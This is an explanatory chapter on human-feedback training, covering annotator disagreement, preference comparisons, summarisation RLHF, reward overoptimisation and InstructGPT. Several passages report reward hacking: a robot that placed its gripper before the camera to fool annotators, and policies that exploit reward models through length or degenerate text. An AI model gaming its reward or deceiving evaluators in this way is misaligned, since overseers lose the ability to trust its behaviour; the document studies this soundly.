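Nie and colleagues screened annotators with easy pairs, on which over 95% of an earlier group of 50 annotators had given the same answer. Candidates first took a test of five such pairs, and about 40% of those applying to label SNLI and MultiNLI failed it. Later, about one pair in ten was a hidden test, and the researchers barred anyone from further work if their accuracy on these pairs fell below 75%.

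The remaining annotators were right on about 92% of the easy pairs, which suggests that careful people make mistakes roughly 8% of the time. The seven people who chose entailment for the woman with headphones could all have made such mistakes, but fifty neutral answers for the parachute are far too many. Nobody chose contradiction for that pair, as some people would have if they were clicking at random. Nie and colleagues also had a completely new group of annotators judge a sample of the pairs, and their answers split in nearly the same proportions.

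These checks can't rule out a misunderstanding that many annotators share, which could also produce a stable second peak. Asking annotators for their reasons helps identify such misunderstandings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason such as misreading the instructions, from human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity or subjectivity. VariErr, a 2024 dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, applies this distinction to natural language inference. Annotators explain each label they choose, then judge in a second round whether the explanations support the labels, as *EVADE* (2025) describes.

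### Training on the whole spread

If a disagreement is real, the training data can preserve it. A soft label gives each category the share of annotators who chose it, q(c), instead of recording only the winner. The loss is then

loss = −Σ q(c) log p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the categories. With the official label "entailment", a model that gives the parachute pair 0.98 for entailment and 0.02 for neutral has a loss of only 0.02, and further training would make it more confident still. With the soft label of 0.5 each, the same prediction costs 1.97. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, which the model reaches by giving each answer a probability of 0.5.

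This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss without a vote beforehand. Training on all 100 answers as separate examples would give the same average loss.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested soft labels on images. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph, for 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on either the usual labels or the new soft ones, called CIFAR-10H. Average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images was 83.5% with the usual labels and 84.5% with the soft ones. On less familiar images, such as zebras that the networks had to classify as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

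These are modest gains for about 50 times as many judgements per image. Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images partly because they produce more disagreement, so the benefit may be smaller for clear photographs.

A blurred photograph of a deer still shows a deer, and the spread of answers measures how hard it is to see. In the parachute example, it isn't clear that any further fact would settle the disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes a related distinction between treating annotators' answers as evidence about an objective fact, when it can be reasonable to reduce them to a single verdict, and using them to learn what a population thinks, when the aim is to estimate the spread itself.

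Even a soft label doesn't record which annotator gave which answer. In a case study of natural language inference, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes disagreement largely to stable differences between annotators, not just to ambiguous items. A 50–50 split could therefore come from two groups who consistently read sentences differently, or from annotators who are all unsure.

Annotators also disagree when they compare a model's replies, and not only because their values differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a 2025 analysis of two datasets of such comparisons, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. Yet major public datasets of this kind record either one annotator's choice or a single consensus.

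## Comparisons of short video clips, 2017

Hopper is a simulated robot with little more than one jointed leg. To teach it a backflip by reinforcement learning, researchers need a reward function, a formula that scores every moment of its movement. The formula has to define a backflip in terms of heights, angles and speeds, and the robot may score well with a movement that nobody would call a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward function that took two hours to write and combined backward roll, height and two smaller terms. The robot trained with it did flip, but much less elegantly than one that had learned from human feedback.

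Demonstrating a backflip would also be difficult, because a person would have to control the joints of a body quite unlike a human one. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and tell which looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained Hopper on about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

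### Earlier uses of comparisons and rewards

Psychologists had studied such choices for ninety years. In 1927, Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* set out a method for measuring qualities that have no physical scale. In the usual version of his model, each item has an average perceived quality, but the impression it makes varies from one occasion to the next. People choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time, so the share who choose A over B shows how far apart their averages are, relative to that variation. Thurstone applied the law to physical stimuli, to the excellence of specimens in an educational scale and to opinions on disputed public issues. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, he called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective".

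In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula for paired comparisons that most reward models use today. Agresti (1992) illustrates such comparisons with wine-tasters who judge brands of chardonnay two at a time. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

In 2002, Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* derived comparisons from search engine clicks, without asking users to make them. A click doesn't prove that a page is relevant. With three ranking methods of clearly different quality, the average position of the links that users clicked was almost the same, between 6.0 and 6.3, because users picked the most promising links they saw. But someone who clicks link 3 and not link 2 has probably seen both, so Joachims recorded a preference for 3 over 2. If the same person also clicked link 7,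 he added a preference for 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6. He then trained a ranking function by classifying pairs of pages, using the difference between their features as the input.

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a trainer watched a program play Tetris and sent it positive or negative reward signals after its moves. The program treated each signal as a label, learned to predict it from features such as the heights of the columns, and always chose the move with the highest predicted reward. It did not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already take later consequences into account. With nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science, it cleared an average of about 66 lines by its third game. Programs that learned from the game alone needed far more practice, but the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

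Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further. Trainers also tend to raise their standards as a program improves, so a move they praised in the first game may get no praise in the third. This shift should affect comparisons less, since the annotator judges both clips by the same standard.

### From a pair of clips to a reward

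The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy controls the robot or plays the game. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. An annotator chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
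3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and the first process uses its updated scores.

The reward model is a classifier of pairs, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, but it scores each step within a clip. A 1.5-second clip of a robot contains between 15 and 60 steps, and the clip's score is the sum of their rewards. If clip A scores 1.2 and clip B scores 0.4, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.69. If she does prefer A, the correction pushes up the reward for every step in A equally, because her choice doesn't show which moment she liked. The model can learn that only over many comparisons, as steps in which the robot rolls backwards keep appearing in the winning clips.

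A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, like a soft label split between two categories, while "can't tell" answers are left out. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.69 to 0.67 and keeps it from ever exceeding 0.95. A careless answer therefore adds at most 3.0 to the loss, however far apart the two scores are.

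### Choosing which clips to show

Annotators can watch only a small fraction of what the policy does, so it matters which clips they see. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the annotators' choices, and used the average of the models' outputs as the reward. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed annotators the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.

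Suppose the three models predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the annotator will prefer clip A. Whichever clip the annotator chooses, at least one model is badly wrong, so the choice is useful for training. If all three predict 0.5, the clips may be equally good.

Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that the models can disagree about pairs where the answer matters little, such as which of two falling robots is doing better when the policy will soon stop falling over anyway. Ideally, the system would estimate how valuable each answer would be before asking for it, but Christiano and colleagues left this to later work.

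Christiano and colleagues also had to decide how long the clips should be. Longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the time. Single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

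### Results against the true score

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function or a game score, and hid it from the system. They blanked out the score on the screen in Atari games. They also let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because ending them would have revealed something about the goal.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared reinforcement learning on the true reward with learning from human choices between clips and from synthetic choices, made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Training on 1,400 synthetic choices worked slightly better than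 training on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a reward later.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices per game, were more uneven. Training on synthetic choices matched or nearly matched training on the true score in Pong and BeamRider, and human choices usually gave similar or slightly worse results than synthetic ones. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human choices worked better than training on the true score. A policy early in training rarely overtakes a car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas annotators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, a policy trained on human choices never got past the first level. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, also list Breakout as a failure, although the original paper reports substantial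 improvement there with synthetic choices.

The Atari clips contained about 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55%. Collecting 5,000 choices took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this labour would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They argued that reducing the number of choices further would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were already comparable.

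Each result with human choices comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five. The annotators also had written criteria. For Hopper's standard task, they had to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and use its height to break ties. These experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that researchers can already describe, which is easier than conveying one they can't.

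The backflip is a better test of the harder case. Christiano and colleagues also used 800 choices to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a policy in Enduro to keep level with other cars. But they gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and had no independent score to check the results against.

### When the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

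These tests used synthetic choices, so annotators' mistakes can't explain the failure. The early clips came from a policy that could hardly play, so they showed few of the situations a better player reaches. As the policy improved, the reward model had to predict rewards for behaviour on which it had no feedback. Leike and colleagues explain that it can overestimate some of these rewards, and the policy then learns the overrated behaviour. New comparisons correct the overestimates because annotators judge what the policy is doing now. Later work measured the problem, known as overoptimisation, in language models.

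Comparisons can't correct a mistake that annotators keep making. OpenAI reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool annotators by placing its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped annotators judge depth.

### Are comparisons better than scores?

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they did not measure this. They also tested training the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, which a program supplied. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither method was consistently ahead on Atari. Human inconsistency can't explain the difference on the robotics tasks, since the program's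 numbers were exact. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the robots' rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict.

The evidence about people comes from elsewhere. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to 100 workers each on Mechanical Turk. At random, workers either estimated a number for each item or said which of two items had the higher number. To make the answers comparable, Shah and colleagues converted the estimates into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

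| Task | Error when comparing | Error when estimating | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than estimating in all seven tasks. In principle, estimates should never do worse, because comparisons can be worked out from them, but people apparently don't compare two distances by estimating each one first. The advantage of comparing was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a model's writing. Taglines have no correct ranking, so the "error" for that task measures only how often workers disagreed with each other.

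A score can still carry more information than a comparison. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that the error in the estimates shrinks at the same rate with either method as answers accumulate, so comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is low enough. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers. In one simulation in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), comparisons, ratings and a mix of the two recovered the true scores almost equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. The paper also describes a setting in which a mix is better than either alone.

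### What a comparison leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a comparison does not show by how much one output is better. Suppose a shop has to choose between two models, P and Q. When a customer has paid twice, P gives the right date for the refund and Q gives the wrong one. When a customer writes to say thank you, Q's reply is warmer than P's. Two annotators make the same choices but would pay very different amounts for each improvement:

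| | Correct refund date (P better) | Warmer reply (Q better) | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | £5.00 | £0.20 | P, by £4.80 |
| Second annotator | £0.50 | £2.00 | Q, by £1.50 |

If both kinds of message are equally common, the first annotator should get P and the second should get Q. But their recorded comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must pick the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Whitfill and Slocum use a case like this in their proof that no such method can always find the preferred model.

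The Bradley–Terry model assigns larger differences in score to more lopsided votes. If 95% of people prefer one reply, the inferred difference is 2.94, compared with 0.20 if 55% do. But a lopsided vote measures how widely people agree rather than how much they care. Nearly everyone would vote against a reply with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, even though the advice matters much more. Thurstone had described a related problem in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. In his example, 71% of judgements favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, yet one gap is one and a half times as large as the other, because impressions of some specimens vary more. Most datasets for language models also contain only one vote per pair, so they don't show the proportions directly.

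The objection applies less to the 2017 video clips. The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, and a clip could contain both good and bad events, so annotators sometimes had to weigh one event against another. With language models, both replies usually answer the same message, so annotators don't usually have to compare replies to different messages.

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that each judgement took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better reply. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on the choices alone.

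The gains were smaller for a full language model. The model trained on amounts favoured the preferred reply about as often as one trained on choices, 51.6% against 51.1%. When cases were weighted by the amount annotators said they would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, but the model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style. The weighted result is partly due to the test using the same kind of amounts as the training. The payments were also hypothetical, so annotators could name any sum without spending it.

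## Summarisation in 2020: imitation and preference training on one task

A robot's backflip is hard to demonstrate, so the 2017 experiments could not show whether comparisons teach a model more than demonstrations do. Summaries allow a more direct test because people have already written millions of them. On the discussion site Reddit, people often add a short summary to their long posts, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these posts to train some language models only to imitate the posters' summaries. They trained others to imitate the summaries first and then to write ones that annotators would prefer.

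### What loose annotation had taught a model in 2019

Several of the same researchers had tried this a year earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model on 60,000 human choices. For each choice, an annotator picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. In the final test, annotators preferred the tuned model's summaries to the posters' own 96% of the time.

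The model had mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and a related model trained on news articles did so 98% of the time. Annotators slightly preferred an even cruder form of copying, choosing the post's first three sentences over the tuned model's summary by 55% to 45%.

Copying is a safe way to be accurate, which partly explains why the tuned model did it. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the tuned model were accurate, compared with only 8 from a model trained on demonstrations, which paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But this doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators mainly checked for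 copying because it is quick. Annotators made the same choice as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers and the 25% expected from guessing.

New comparisons arrived continuously during training, which made careless work hard to catch. By the time the researchers identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

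### Teaching annotators the task

Stiennon and colleagues instead collected their comparisons in large batches and spent much more time on the annotators. The researchers first compared summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions. They then gave new annotators paid training, which included showing them which summary the researchers had chosen for some pairs and why. They dropped annotators who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. The rest could ask questions in a chat room and were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so they had no financial reason to rush.

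Before comparing two summaries, annotators read them without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The annotators then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

On pairs of summaries from one of the imitating models, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). An annotator was therefore probably about as reliable as a second researcher, but not more reliable. The 77% is not directly comparable with the 46% from 2019, because annotators now chose between two options instead of four, and guessing would give 50%. The clearer sign of improvement is that annotators now agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other, which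 they had not done in 2019.

The dataset had 64,832 comparisons, most judged by one person. A majority vote of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator, but Stiennon and colleagues still preferred to have annotators judge new pairs. They also found that leaving out the answers annotators were unsure about made the reward model less accurate.

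### Imitation against preference

For imitation, Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned models of several sizes, all built like OpenAI's GPT-3, on most of these. Both the reward models and the policies trained by RLHF started from the imitating models, so the preference-trained models had learned from example summaries as well as preferences.

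Annotators compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the model's summary 43% of the time for the largest imitation-trained model, which had 13 billion parameters, 61% for a preference-trained model with only 1.3 billion, and about 70% for a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would be preferred about half the time, because its summaries would be indistinguishable from theirs. The largest imitation-trained model was already close to that level, so making it bigger could not have helped much.

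One post shows the difference. A 20-year-old asks for tips on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could suggest that the relationship has just ended. The imitating model left out that this was his first date, while the preference-trained model included it, along with the cycle ride to the beach and the request for tips.

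The improvement carried over to news articles, on which these models had received no specific training. Annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation on Reddit | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, preference training on Reddit | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation on news | 5.40 |
| Reference summary from the news site | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 |

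The last two rows seem to repeat the failure of 2019, so Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which annotators had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The annotators' choices were mostly reasonable, because the reference summaries treated as ground truth were often poor.

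However, the experiment did not test imitation and preference training on quite equal terms. People trained by the researchers spent thousands of paid hours making the comparisons, while Reddit users wrote their summaries for other readers of the forum, without instructions or feedback. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would spend the same effort on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. Their experiment shows that training on carefully collected judgements beat training on the summaries that happened to be available, but not that an hour of judging is worth more than an hour of careful writing.

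### How much of the gain was length

The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts an annotator's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitating model of the same size.

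Some of that third may be a real improvement, since a summary that covers more is often more useful. But the reward model favoured length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries with small edits, then asked other annotators to choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made the summary longer, both the annotators and the reward model preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, annotators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model only about two thirds of the time.

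The 48-token limit left the policy little room to exploit this bias by padding its summaries, but a chatbot's replies have no such limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues as evidence that length can account for much of RLHF's apparent improvement.

### Why choosing can beat imitating

A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce bad summaries as well as good ones. If a quarter of posters write vague summaries, the model lowers its loss by giving vague summaries a quarter of the probability. The model also continues human text during training but its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that training did not cover.

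Even an unreliable judge can filter out some of a model's bad summaries by choosing between pairs, without having to write any. Suppose a model trained by imitation writes a good summary 60% of the time. It writes two, and a judge who recognises the better one 73% of the time picks between them. Both are good with probability 0.36, and exactly one is good with probability 0.48, so the chosen summary is good with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.73, or about 71%.

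This works only if judging is easier than writing. A judge who guesses leaves the figure at 60%, and one who recognises the better summary only 40% of the time lowers it to 55%. Reddit posts are short enough to read in full, so an annotator can check a summary against the source. Checking a summary of a long technical report may take as much expertise as writing one. Even on short posts, the annotators of 2019 seem to have replaced a hard judgement with an easier one, which the model then learned.

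Judging summaries also becomes harder as the model improves. Annotators agreed with each other on 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, but on only 60% of pairs from the preference-trained model. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 6 points, but a decline is plausible because two good summaries differ less than a good one and a bad one.

### When a higher score means a worse summary

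To test how far they could rely on a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of theirs, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had annotators compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. As the policies moved away from the imitating model, annotators at first preferred their summaries more often. As they moved further still, annotators preferred them less often, although the reward model predicted that approval would keep rising. This decline is called overoptimisation.

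The main policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the imitating models. With a policy at 250, the summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, unemployment and a colleague who watches Netflix at work are nearly the same sentence, usually ending with "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about. Annotators presumably never saw text like this when they labelled the reward model's training data, so they had no chance to prefer other summaries to it.

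Automatic measures have the same problem. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Measuring this curve precisely with people would be expensive, because every point needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimised policies against these models. They defined the true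 quality of the policies' replies as the gold model's score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't change any parameters, but its choices still differ from the model's ordinary replies, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score is approximately

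best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That gives d = α/2β and a gain of α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples:

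| Replies sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first four samples give almost two thirds of the possible gain. Going from 147 to 60,000 samples takes 400 times as much computing and makes the replies worse. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

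Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Picking replies with high scores then favours positive noise as well as quality, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but stricter selection never makes the replies worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

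The KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this, did not improve the trade-off in their experiments. Quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their setup also excludes any gap between the labels and what people want, because the gold model is right by definition.

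### Can the fall be delayed?

Larger reward models helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where β shrank steadily as the reward model grew. Halving β in the example above moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and doubles its height. A larger policy made little difference to where the peak occurred, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the 14-billion-parameter judge was the best size for training a 4-billion-parameter policy. In a formula fitted to 16 configurations, each doubling of such a judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, which means winning about 69% of comparisons against the policy trained with the smaller judge. This is evidence that larger judges raise the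 policy's peak, but not necessarily that they delay it. With judges that reasoned first, larger policies reached their peak earlier, unlike in the 2022 experiments.

More comparisons raise the peak too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons improves quality as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. Their theory also implies that the divergence a developer can safely allow grows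 only with log M.

An ensemble combines several reward models and can penalise replies on which the models disagree. A cautious version by Coste and colleagues, described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), uses the lowest score any model gives. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary summary at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one at 0.3, 1.9 and 2.5. Averaging the scores ranks the strange summary higher, at 1.57 to 1.0, but taking the minimum ranks the ordinary one higher, at 0.9 to 0.3. If all three models overrate long summaries, though, the minimum score will still be too high.

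*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that cautious ensembles can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy. Ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Even then, all members make some of the same errors. Models trained on the same annotators' choices are likely to share those annotators' biases.

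Overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

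Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps, as it did in 2017. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but the gains shrink with each round.

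## InstructGPT: a small labelled set on top of a pretrained model

The summarisation models learned a single task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers might ask for, from short stories to explanations of computer code. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had pretrained on text from the internet, and called the tuned models InstructGPT. The largest had 175 billion parameters.

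GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and an instruction has many plausible continuations. When asked what a list in some code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice answers labelled A to D. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more requests for stories. GPT-3 did answer the question about the code roughly half the time, so the problem was not simply a lack of ability.

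AlexNet had to learn what a husky looks like from ImageNet's labelled photographs. InstructGPT started from a pretrained model, so its annotators did not have to teach it English or programming. They mostly had to make a helpful answer more likely than other continuations of the prompt, such as an exam question or a list of similar requests. Picking out a kind of reply that the model already gives half the time takes 1 bit of information, and one that it gives once in a thousand attempts takes about 10.

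Around 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT wrote a story about a frog in French. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

### Three stages and their data

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. These contractors' preferences may not match other people's. The researchers screened applicants with a test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised offensive text and how often they ranked replies as the researchers did. Few customers had been giving GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors wrote the first prompts. Later prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT.

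| Stage | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | What annotators supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written reply |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The researchers turned some instructions into several demonstrations by attaching different sample questions and answers, so there were fewer distinct instructions than demonstrations. The demonstrations were also short, with replies to the annotators' own prompts averaging 38 tokens.

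In the first stage, the model went through the demonstrations 16 times. Its loss on unseen demonstrations started to rise after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop, but people's ratings of its replies kept improving. The loss increases when a model confidently chooses different words from the annotator's, which hardly matters to someone reading the reply.

In the second stage, a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings. The same reward model was used for policies of every size because training one with 175 billion parameters was unstable. In the third stage, the policy generated about 256,000 replies, or roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a model trained on the demonstrations.

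Fine-tuning took little computation compared with pretraining. For the largest model, pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), supervised fine-tuning used 4.9, and reinforcement learning used 60.

### One ranking, many comparisons

A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, because each reply can be paired with K−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four replies give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

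Those comparisons overlap. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C adds no information. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. The reward model overfitted, meaning that it began to memorise its examples, before it had gone through the data once. A reply ranked among nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model was correcting itself on the same text up to eight separate times. The researchers then kept all the comparisons from one ranking together and averaged their losses:

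loss = −[2 / (K(K−1))] Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The model now scores each reply once and makes a single correction based on all the pairs. This stopped the overfitting and saved computing. Averaging also prevents a ranking of nine replies from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

### What the annotators preferred

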